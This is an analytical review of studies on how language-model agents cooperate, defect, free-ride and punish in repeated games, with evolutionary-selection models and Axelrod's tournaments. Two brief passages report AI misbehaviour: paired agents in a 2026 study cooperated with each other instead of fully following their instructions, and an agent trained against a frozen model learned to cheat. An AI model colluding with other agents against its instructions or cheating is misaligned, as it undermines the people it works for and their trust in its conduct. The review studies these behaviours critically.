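Other data suggest that a model's own last move matters. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, recorded 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemma games, each between two copies of one of five commercial models. A model's next move generally depended more on its own previous move than on its partner's. Han and colleagues also labelled each player with the rule that came closest to matching its moves: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat or win-stay-lose-shift. Of the players labelled tit-for-tat, 94.6 per cent fitted none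 of the four rules exactly.

Tournament results are weaker evidence. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) reported that language models did at least as well as the best of 240 classical strategies and were cooperative at first, ready to retaliate and somewhat forgiving. The study compared models with only ten people, and it gives contradictory accounts of whether the models or the people adapted faster when a partner changed strategy.

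### Cooperation in the last round

A player who cooperates only for the sake of future rounds should defect in the last one. When people know how long a game will last, only about 10 to 20 per cent cooperate at the end. The table gives the percentage of games in which selected models from Affonso's study cooperated in the first, ninth and tenth rounds.

| Model | Games | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
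|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 and similar Claude models treat cooperation as a "terminal value", something worth doing for its own sake. Affonso cites as evidence these last-round figures and the models' written reasoning, where fairness and mutual benefit come up more often than in the reasoning of other developers' models.

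Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round of 41 out of 72 games, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 45 to 68 per cent. That range is well above the rate for people, so chance is unlikely to explain the result, even though each combination of game and partner was tried only once.

But a terminal value is not the only possible explanation. Opus 4.6 cooperated after only 4.5 per cent of its partners' defections, so at most it valued returning cooperation, not cooperating regardless of how its partner behaved. Its last-round figure also combines partners who had just cooperated with partners who had just defected. If 59 per cent of partners cooperated in round nine, Opus 4.6 would reach 56.9 per cent in round ten by reciprocating at its usual rates. The data therefore fit a model that follows the same rule in every round and ignores how many remain.

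Affonso accepts that these models may not apply backward induction. But defecting in the last round requires only noticing that no round follows. A model that failed to notice this would look the same in these data as one that noticed it and cooperated anyway. A better test would use only games in which both players had cooperated throughout, and check whether the model understood that the game was about to end.

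Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 evidently respond to the end of the game. Affonso interprets Gemini's pattern as building a reputation and then exploiting it. A model could produce the same pattern by following a simple rule to defect in the last round, without planning the defection while it cooperated. Neither model extended end-of-game reasoning far back from the last round, since both still cooperated in about half of the ninth rounds.

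### Changes between model versions

Cooperation changed sharply between versions of some models in Affonso's data. Among OpenAI's models, it fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 in GPT-5 Mini, and from 15.1 per cent in GPT-4.1 Nano to 1.5 in GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5 in 2.5 Flash and 56.8 in 3 Flash. All of these models were in the cheaper group, so they played under the same design.

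The larger models did not show the same steady fall in cooperation for OpenAI or steady rise for Google. GPT-4.1 cooperated in 53.7 per cent of moves, GPT-5.3 in 23.0 and GPT-5.4 in 48.4. Cooperation fell from 56.2 per cent in Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Defection nearly doubled from 49.7 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 93.7 per cent in GPT-5 Mini. A company that replaced the older model with the newer one would immediately get a much less cooperative agent, even if nobody had intended that. Affonso mistakenly warns that the new model would defect 33 times as often, but the factor of 33 compares the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

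The cause is unknown. Affonso suspects differences in how developers fine-tune their models, but the study only compares finished models. Testing this explanation would require training the same model in different ways.

### Reasoning models, free-riding and punishment

One proposed cause is training models to reason at length before they answer. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested this with a public goods game in which players can reward or punish one another. They based the game on Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach's 2006 experiment with people.

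Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and a group that did not. It then decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute to its group's project. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among the group's members. With all seven agents in one group, each contributed token returned only about 0.23 tokens to its contributor. In the group with rewards and punishments, an agent could then spend one token to give another member one token or to take away three. The agents' labels changed every round, so no agent could punish another for what it did in an earlier round.

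| Players | Average contribution | Moves contributing 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Near zero in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |

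The last five rows show OpenAI models trained to reason. o1-mini usually chose the group without sanctions and wrote that contributing nothing there would maximise its payoff. Llama and GPT-4o nearly always joined the group with sanctions and contributed most of their tokens.

All the language models used rewards more often than punishments, while people mostly punished. Llama matched people's contributions without the costly punishment that people use to sustain them. In this game, a reward only moves a token from one player to another, whereas a punishment destroys four tokens in total. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether the models understand deterrence at all. Their experiment rarely tested this, because hardly anyone in the cooperative groups was free-riding.

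The link between reasoning and free-riding is less clear than the title *Corrupted by Reasoning* implies. o3-mini contributed more on average as its reasoning effort increased, and it hardly ever free-rode at low and medium effort. The results for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini each come from a single run. The reasoning models also differ from Llama and GPT-4o in ways other than reasoning.

Affonso's data include two models that played both with and without extended reasoning, and comparing each model with itself removes most of those other differences. Switching reasoning on made almost no difference to cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.3 per cent of moves with reasoning and 39.8 per cent without it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 26.5 per cent with reasoning and 28.5 per cent without it. Training a model to reason might still affect cooperation in ways this comparison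 cannot show.

Llama 3.3 70B also behaved differently in the two studies. It was the most generous model in the public goods game with sanctions, but it cooperated on only 19.9 per cent of its moves in Affonso's study. Llama and o1-mini kept the same general patterns when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the settings of the public goods game and rewrote the prompt as a story. A model can therefore behave consistently within one kind of game and quite differently in another.

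### Wording, stakes and language

Results also differ between studies because researchers give models different instructions about what to aim for. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues left the goal open, whereas Han and colleagues told their agents to minimise their own penalties. Even the layout of such an instruction can matter. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told every agent that it was strategic and aimed to maximise its payoff, presenting this description as prose, a bulleted list or a table. The agents then played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma.

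When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, their cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the bulleted list than with the prose. The gap between formats was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

Against a partner that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the prose. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, so defecting against this partner earned 5 points and cooperating earned 3. GPT-5.2 must therefore have defected almost every time with the table and cooperated almost every time with the prose.

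Describing the game in moral terms raised cooperation, but changing how the prompt displayed earlier moves had little effect. Ye and colleagues recommend checking each model separately, because a test on DeepSeek alone would have found almost no sensitivity to layout.

Clear instructions do not guarantee that an agent will put its user's goals first. In a 2026 study from Stanford and Georgia Tech, paired agents cooperated with each other instead of fully following their instructions.

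Studies also disagree because they use different numbers of rounds. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models consistently defect when they play a social dilemma only once, whereas in Affonso's study the larger Claude models cooperated in the first round of every ten-round game.

In theory, multiplying every payoff by the same factor should not matter, because the best reply to any strategy stays the same. Han and colleagues tested this with ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, and wrote the prompts in five languages. The table gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rate across the ten scales.

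| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The models responded differently to the size of the payoffs. Grok mostly defected when payoffs were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as they grew. Averaging the five models hides much of this variation because their changes partly cancel out. People also respond to the size of the stakes, though usually modestly.

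Han and colleagues also told each agent either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At the two smallest scales, where no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told they were cooperative, but Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish description at every scale. The cause is unknown. The prompt presented the game as a police interrogation, so some models may have interpreted "cooperative" as helpful to the police, which in the classic story means betraying one's partner, though this would not explain why the effect depended on scale.

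The effect of scale was also about twice as large in some languages as in others for every model. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts described penalties and then told the agent to maximise its reward, so this muddled wording may explain some of the variation. The most cooperative language also differed between models, which makes a common cultural explanation unlikely.

Claude Haiku 4.5's average cooperation rates were similar in two studies, but this may not reflect a stable disposition. The model cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time in Affonso's study and between 37 and 45 per cent in that of Han and colleagues, but the second range averages over opposite personas. Ye and colleagues changed the same model's cooperation rate by about 77 points through layout alone.

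### Contributions that do not follow the risk

If a model's cooperation responds to incentives, it should change when cooperating stops being worthwhile. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using a game modelled on climate negotiations. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p.

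An equal share of the target is 20 units, which leaves each player with 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep 40(1 − p). Contributing equally is therefore better for the group only when p is above 1/2.

Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every risk above zero, and Grok 4.20 usually contributed far more. At zero risk, where a contribution costs the contributor and helps nobody, every model except GPT-5.6 Luna still contributed. Caution might explain contributions at low risk, because a disaster would take everything, but not at zero risk. People who played the original version reached the target in half of the games at a risk of 90 per cent and in none at 10 per cent.

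Huynh and colleagues then removed the moral language from the prompt and, in one condition, added that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered to it. The table gives average contributions out of 40.

| Model | Zero risk, no stated goal | Zero risk, stated goal | 10% risk, stated goal | 90% risk, stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
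| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Claude Haiku's contributions at zero risk almost disappeared once the prompt stated a selfish goal. This counts against the idea that Haiku places an overriding value on contributing, though Affonso suggested this about larger Claude models in other games. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk.

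When asked separately, Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which choice had the higher average payoff, and their answers changed correctly with the risk, but their contributions in the game hardly changed. Because a model's answers may not match its play, asking whether it understands backward induction would not reveal how it will play the last round.

The models responded to their partners, but often not by reciprocating. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted players who always contributed nothing or always contributed 4. Claude Haiku contributed about twice as much with the generous players as with the selfish ones, 15.3 units compared with 7.8. Gemini, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen contributed less with generous partners than with selfish ones. Contributing nothing was the most profitable choice in both situations, because generous partners would reach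 the pool's target without the model's help and selfish partners made the target unreachable. Giving less when partners are generous is free-riding, which this game rewards more directly than a prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat does.

Qwen also tended to contribute 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of six Qwen agents therefore reached the target in only 2 per cent of games, even though they would have reached it every time by repeating their ninth-round contributions in the last round. Qwen skipped the last contribution as often when the group needed it as when the group did not, so it was responding to the round number rather than the amount in the pool. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

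## What selection does to agents that reciprocate

If users keep the agents that earn high payoffs and drop those that earn low ones, the mix of agents changes over time, even if no agent learns anything. Biologists study the same process in animals, where types that earn more leave more offspring. Their mathematics applies to any population in which successful types become more common.

### Evolutionary stability

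In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price worked out when a population can resist newcomers. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can displace it. Let E(A, B) be the payoff to a player using strategy A against one using strategy B. Then A is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy B, either

E(A, A) > E(B, A), or

E(A, A) = E(B, A) and E(A, B) > E(B, B).

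A rare newcomer nearly always meets A, so its success depends mostly on how well it does against A compared with how well A does against itself. If they do equally well, the outcome depends on how each does in its occasional meetings with newcomers.

The replicator equation describes how the shares of different types change:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Here xᵢ is type i's share of the population, fᵢ is its average payoff against the current mix, and f̄ is the population's average payoff. A type's share grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when its payoff is below average. A share of zero stays at zero because the rate of change is proportional to the share.

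### The foothold that tit-for-tat needs

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a continuation probability of 0.8, two tit-for-tat players each earn 3 points a round, or 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15 in total. Against a player who always defects, tit-for-tat earns nothing in the first round and 1 point a round afterwards, for a total of 4. The defector earns 5 points in the first round and then the same 4, for a total of 9. Two defectors earn 5 each.

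| Player's total payoff | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 15 | 4 |
| Always defect | 9 | 5 |

If tit-for-tat players make up a share x of the population, they average 15x + 4(1 − x) and defectors average 9x + 5(1 − x). The difference is 7x − 1, so the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(7x − 1).

Tit-for-tat spreads only when it makes up more than one seventh of the population. At 10 per cent, it scores 5.1 to the defectors' 5.4 and dies out. At 20 per cent, it scores 6.2 to their 5.8 and takes over. Tit-for-tat never outscores a defector it plays, and it spreads only because it scores so highly in games with other reciprocators.

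The threshold falls as games get longer, to 1/17 at δ = 0.9. But a single reciprocator among defectors earns less than they do at any δ, so the threshold doesn't explain how reciprocity first took hold. Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton suggested in 1981 that early reciprocators met each other more often than chance would predict, as relatives and neighbours do. If a few tit-for-tat players in a population of defectors play a fraction p of their games with each other, they earn 15p + 4(1 − p) at δ = 0.8, which is more than the defectors' 5 when p is above 1/11.

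### How defectors get back in

Once everyone plays tit-for-tat, a lone defector earns 9 where the others earn 15, so defectors cannot invade. But unconditional cooperators can enter the population. They earn 15 against both tit-for-tat and each other, exactly what tit-for-tat earns, so both comparisons in the definition end in ties. Selection therefore favors neither type, and in any finite population their shares will change by chance alone.

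A defector earns 25 from an unconditional cooperator but only 9 from a tit-for-tat player. If unconditional cooperators have drifted up to a share y of the population, a rare defector averages 9 + 16y. Once y passes 3/8, this exceeds the 15 that cooperators earn from each other, and defectors spread. Unconditional cooperators then fare worst, because they earn nothing from a defector while tit-for-tat players earn 4. Cooperation recovers if tit-for-tat players make up more than one seventh of the population that remains after the unconditional cooperators have gone. Otherwise, the population ends in defection.

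In 1987 Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved that, if future rounds matter enough, no pure strategy (one that never randomises) is stable against every mixture of rivals. In their example, tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, and suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies its partner. Against ordinary tit-for-tat, the suspicious player sets off alternating retaliation, and tit-for-tat earns about 11.1. Tit-for-two-tats ignores the first defection and earns 12. Both earn 15 in all their other games, so tit-for-two-tats gains on tit-for-tat while mutation keeps supplying a few suspicious players. Once tit-for-two-tats is common enough, suspicious players do well too, because they earn 17 from it.

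The general proof uses the same construction. Any resident strategy has a variant that acts identically among residents and differs only after some move that residents never make. A third strategy can make that move and then reward the variant's response more than the resident's. The variant then does better than the resident, so the resident is not stable.

The argument holds only if moves are free of error. Boyd showed in 1989 that occasional mistakes can restore stability, because every situation then arises sooner or later, and strategies that would respond differently no longer earn equal payoffs. The theorem also doesn't establish how long cooperation lasts, and drift in a large population can be very slow.

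### Axelrod's tournaments revisited

Axelrod's two computer tournaments did most to establish tit-for-tat's reputation. Each entry played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, and the highest average score won. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won the first tournament against 13 other entries. It also won the second, which had 63 strategies and used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Axelrod drew the game lengths for the second tournament beforehand and kept them from the players, so no strategy could exploit a known last round. He attributed tit-for-tat's success to the fact that it never defected first, retaliated and then forgave, was simple, and played the same way whether or not its partner earned more.

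Axelrod's tournament counted every entry equally. To simulate selection, he also ran later generations in which entries with higher scores had more copies. Tit-for-tat again did best. Paul Harrington's entry, which had placed eighth in the tournament, did well at first by exploiting weaker programs, then declined as those programs disappeared.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code for the 63 strategies running again. The code that ran the tournament is lost, so they rebuilt it and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the repetitions and an entry by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so different random numbers could well have produced a different winner. Most entries moved by three places at most, but Danny Champion's strategy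 fell from second to twelfth. Knight and colleagues had corrected a bug in it, a counter that did not reset between games, but they could not establish whether the bug affected the original result.

Their more important finding is that tit-for-tat's success depended partly on its opponents. The entrants to the second tournament knew that tit-for-tat had won the first, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated with it. On average the entries cooperated in 75 per cent of moves, which suits tit-for-tat. Adding one new strategy to this field raised tit-for-tat's chance of winning to 85 per cent.

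Tit-for-tat does less well under other conditions. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1 per cent of moves at random, average cooperation fell to 65 per cent. Borufsen's entry, which can break out of a chain of retaliation, finished tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. In a field of 272 strategies without errors, Borufsen's was the best of the original entries but finished only sixteenth. Programs that several of the same researchers had optimised by machine learning in earlier work took most of the top places. These programs cooperated with each other and exploited weaker opponents, but they had an advantage because they had been trained against many of the same strategies. As with Harrington's entry, their high scores may depend on opponents that selection would remove.

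### Selection among AI models

Selection acts on language models even though they do not reproduce, because users switch to those that perform better, and developers copy methods that worked and retire models that did not. The process differs from genetic evolution partly in that a company can replace a model for all its users overnight, with no intermediate generations. Users also choose a model for its coding, price or speed, and get its way of responding to defection along with these, so selection acts on reciprocity only where reciprocity affects the results people look at.

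Tewolde and colleagues simulated the simplest version of this, in which users move towards whichever model earns most. Their benchmark, CoopEval, includes GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. These six models played a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a traveller's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. Each model was told to maximise its own points.

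Each game had a plain version and versions that each added one of four mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile. Repetition kept the same players together, with a 0.8 probability of continuing after each round and a record of the last three rounds. Reputation changed the partners each round and let players see a partner's past moves. Mediation let players hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone could read beforehand. For example, a mediator might cooperate if all players delegated and defect otherwise. Contracts let players agree on payments that depended on each player's actions. The models wrote the proposed mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

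Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of models three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions. They then started with a population split equally among the six models and applied 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Equal shares of six models | After selection |
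|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not available |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not available |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated much, doing so in about half of its moves outside the public goods game. The other models took advantage of this, and GPT-4o averaged −0.13, worse than if everyone had defected. Selection therefore removed the most cooperative model and, with it, the little cooperation that existed.

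When the game was repeated, selection had the opposite effect. It changed only the models' shares of the population, not their behaviour. As unreliable partners became rarer, the remaining models met each other more often and cooperated more. The one-seventh example shows the same effect, but CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which raise the threshold to one quarter. If two of six models played pure tit-for-tat, they would exceed that threshold.

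Mediation started out weaker than contracts, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when delegating was clearly in their interest. GPT-4o sometimes recognised the best move and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Once selection had made these models rarer, the two mechanisms did equally well. One good proposal was usually enough, and in most games at least one proposal won every player's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

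Contracts also redistributed payoffs. With equal shares, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned from full cooperation. Claude averaged only 0.56 because it was sometimes too generous to models that defected. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen ranked second among the six models at first but second from last after selection because, like Harrington's entry, it had relied on partners that did not survive.

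Reputation has no post-selection scores, because the players changed partners every round and so produced no table of payoffs for each pairing. Its initial scores are still surprisingly low. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among rational players, at least when reputation includes earlier partners' records, yet that version of reputation had the lowest initial score of any mechanism.

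The near-perfect scores after selection support only limited conclusions. The replicator equation cannot introduce a type that was absent at the start, so the simulation only changed the shares of six existing models. A developer could fine-tune a new agent to exploit the survivors, a case Tewolde and colleagues leave to future work. Piche and colleagues did something close to this when they trained a new agent against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, and it learned to cheat. The scores also can't be used to tell whether the survivors reciprocate or cooperate with everyone, because both earn the same payoffs until a defector arrives. Finally, selection ran separately for each game and mechanism, which in effect assumes that users could pick a different model for every kind of dilemma.

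Varying δ from 0.7 to 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma, or the visible history from two to four rounds, made little difference to the result for repetition. Cooperation can last at any δ above 0.5 with these payoffs, so these values of δ don't test whether the models would stop cooperating when δ is too low to sustain it.

### Letting language models write the strategies

Another approach has the model write a complete strategy beforehand instead of playing the game itself. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), by Willis and colleagues, introduced this method with ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model describes 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in words, and a model then turns each description into a program. The programs play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

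Selection then acts on a population of 12 agents, each of which has one of the three attitudes and picks a random strategy of that kind for each game. In each step of this Moran process, a copy of one agent replaces another, and agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied. The run ends when all 12 agents share an attitude. If payoffs made no difference, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share of the population, or one third if all three started equal.

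Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied the method to four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and then to four Chinese models in *Not a Monolith* (2026). The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive agents when the prompt described the game directly. In the noisy versions, each move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping.

| Model that wrote the strategies | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Two-thirds aggressive at start | Two-thirds aggressive, noise |
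|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 42 | 37 | 75 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1 | 44 | 19 | 77 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 28 | 17 | 59 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 | 35 | 45 | 72 |
| If payoffs made no difference | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

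Without noise, aggressive strategies nearly always declined, because the "cooperative" strategies mostly reciprocated. The cooperative strategies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote cooperated in 99 per cent of moves with each other but only 30 per cent with aggressive strategies. Aggressive agents earned about 1.9 points a round against them, while cooperative agents earned 3 points from each other. Because games lasted 1,000 rounds, a small group of reciprocators could resist a takeover.

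Noise removed much of this protection, as the analysis of tit-for-tat's errors would predict. In the extreme case, Qwen3-Max, cooperative strategies cooperated with aggressive ones in about one round in a thousand, which suggests that they tried once and never again. This deters exploitation but also prevents cooperation from resuming after an error, which may explain why noise raised the final share of aggression from 1 to 44 per cent when the strategies started in equal numbers. With noise and an aggressive majority, aggression exceeded its starting share in three of the twelve combinations of model and prompt in the first of Zúñiga Bolívar's studies (two according to the text, but the results include 70, 73 and 77 per cent) and in six of twelve in the second.

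Whether cooperative or neutral agents win is much less informative. Cooperative agents won more runs than either rival in ten of the twelve combinations with Western models (*Not a Monolith* says nine) and in six of twelve with Chinese models. But neutral strategies usually cooperated almost as much as cooperative ones, so many of these results are close to ties. The Chinese study used GPT-5.4 Mini to write all the code so that differences in programming skill would not be mistaken for differences in attitude. When Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 rewrite just a tenth of the programs, the number of combinations in which cooperative agents won the most runs rose from six to nine.

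Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the laboratory behind a model matters more than the country, because Qwen and Kimi resist aggression while DeepSeek and GLM give way to it. The evidence for these pairs comes from the direct prompt and does not hold when the prompt is reworded. When the prompt presented the dilemma as a real situation such as a trade negotiation, aggression won more often against Kimi's strategies (18 per cent of runs) than against DeepSeek's (13 per cent). The study also tested only one model from each laboratory. Its 500 simulated runs per condition make small differences statistically significant, but they all reuse a single set of 75 strategies, and a model asked again might write different ones.

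Asking models to criticise and rewrite their strategies appeared to make aggression more successful. With an aggressive majority and no noise, aggressive strategies won 59 per cent of runs after Claude Sonnet 4.6 revised them, up from 12 per cent. Zúñiga Bolívar warns that such prompting could make deployed systems more aggressive. But the revised strategies, though still labelled aggressive, must have cooperated with each other most of the time, because two of them earned an average of 2.43 points a round from each other, compared with 1.00 for the originals. A population made up entirely of them would be much closer to mutual cooperation than to mutual defection.

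These studies measure what a model writes when asked for a certain attitude, which is a weak guide to how it would act unprompted. Studies with other designs also give conflicting results. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran evolutionary tournaments in which models chose their moves directly, and likewise found Gemini models more aggressive than OpenAI's. Vallinder and Hughes tested older models in a donor game that depends on reputation and found OpenAI's the least cooperative. When Willis and colleagues extended their method to hundreds of agents that copied each other's strategies, newer models produced worse outcomes for the group.

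### Punishment in a simulated café

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proposed in 1992 that costly punishment could survive selection through "moralists", who punish both defectors and anyone who fails to punish. Dissanayake, De Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested this idea with eight agents running on Llama 3.3 70B. The agents met in a simulated café and pub, split the bill, and could defect by ordering the expensive meal.

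Each agent followed one of four assigned strategies. Moralists cooperated and punished as described. Cooperator-punishers punished defectors only, easy-going cooperators punished nobody, and reluctant cooperators defected until someone punished them, then cooperated from then on. After each meal, an agent compared its payoff π_A with that of a randomly chosen other agent, π_B, and copied that agent's strategy with probability

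1 / (1 + e^−(π_B − π_A)).

An agent that is 2 points behind switches 88 per cent of the time, and one that is level still switches half the time.

Dissanayake and colleagues ran six simulations of ten meals, one for each combination of two starting populations and three levels of punishment. When punished agents lost six times as much as their punishers, moralists took over both populations. When they lost three times as much, moralists took over one population and cooperator-punishers took over the other. When the prompt gave no figures and left the model to judge the losses, reluctant cooperators came to dominate the population in which they had started as the largest group.

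The outcome fits Boyd and Richerson's model, but the language model contributed little to that outcome. The agents carried out their assigned strategies without error, so the payoffs and the copying rule determined which strategies spread. Once only moralists and cooperator-punishers remain, nobody defects or fails to punish, and the two strategies earn the same. Which one takes over then depends on chance, and in a population of eight this happens quickly. The test was also easy, since no strategy defected again after being punished once. Dissanayake and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and call for longer runs with more agents.

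### People and AI agents in one population

*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (2024), by Arend Hintze and Christoph Adami, used an evolutionary simulation to test whether AI agents in a mixed population can make people more cooperative, with evolving players standing in for people. According to *Study asks*, a Michigan State University news article about the work, agents that always cooperated did not make the players more cooperative. When the players could decide how cooperative the agents were, the outcome was worse, because the players left the contributing to the agents and kept the benefits. Agents that imitated the players helped by lowering the threshold at which cooperation takes hold.

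A simplified calculation shows why imitation works. Suppose five members of a group can each contribute one unit, and the game multiplies the total by r and divides it equally. A contributor gets back r/5 from their own unit, so they gain by contributing only if r is above 5. An agent that always contributes doesn't change this threshold, because it adds r/5 to everyone's payoff whether or not they contribute. But if one of the five is an agent that copies a particular player, that player's contribution brings in a second unit. The player then gets back 2r/5 and gains by contributing if r is above 2.5. A player who controls an agent can do even better by making it contribute while contributing nothing themselves.

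*Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) compared "Samaritan" agents, which help everyone, with "Discriminatory" agents, which refuse to help defectors. Samaritans produced more cooperation among the simulated people when differences in payoff only moderately influenced whom those people imitated. Discriminatory agents produced more when that influence was strong. So the value of reciprocity in an AI agent depends partly on how closely people follow their material interests.

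Experiments suggest that many people are more willing to defect for their own gain against a machine than against another person. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) had people play single and repeated prisoner's dilemmas with an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a human, and measured what they believed about their partners. People exploited the agents even though they expected them to cooperate, so distrust cannot explain the defections. With a human partner, guilt or a sense of fairness often outweighs the gain from defecting.

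That restraint varies between cultures. Participants in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, and felt bad about exploiting humans but not machines. Participants in Japan played the same way with both and felt the same about it afterwards. Cooperation also depends on what people believe about their partner. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated more with bots than with human partners, but this advantage disappeared when they learned they were playing a bot, and it did not return even though the bot played cooperatively in the following rounds.

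## Reputation and the effect of being watched

Direct reciprocity requires partners to meet again. Indirect reciprocity can also work between strangers who will never meet again, but only if other players learn what an agent did. People, and perhaps language models, may also act differently just because they believe someone is watching, even if the observer can do nothing to them.

### Image scoring

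Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a simple form of indirect reciprocity in 1998. Each player has an image score, which rises when the player helps someone and falls when the player refuses. Donors help only recipients whose score is high enough.

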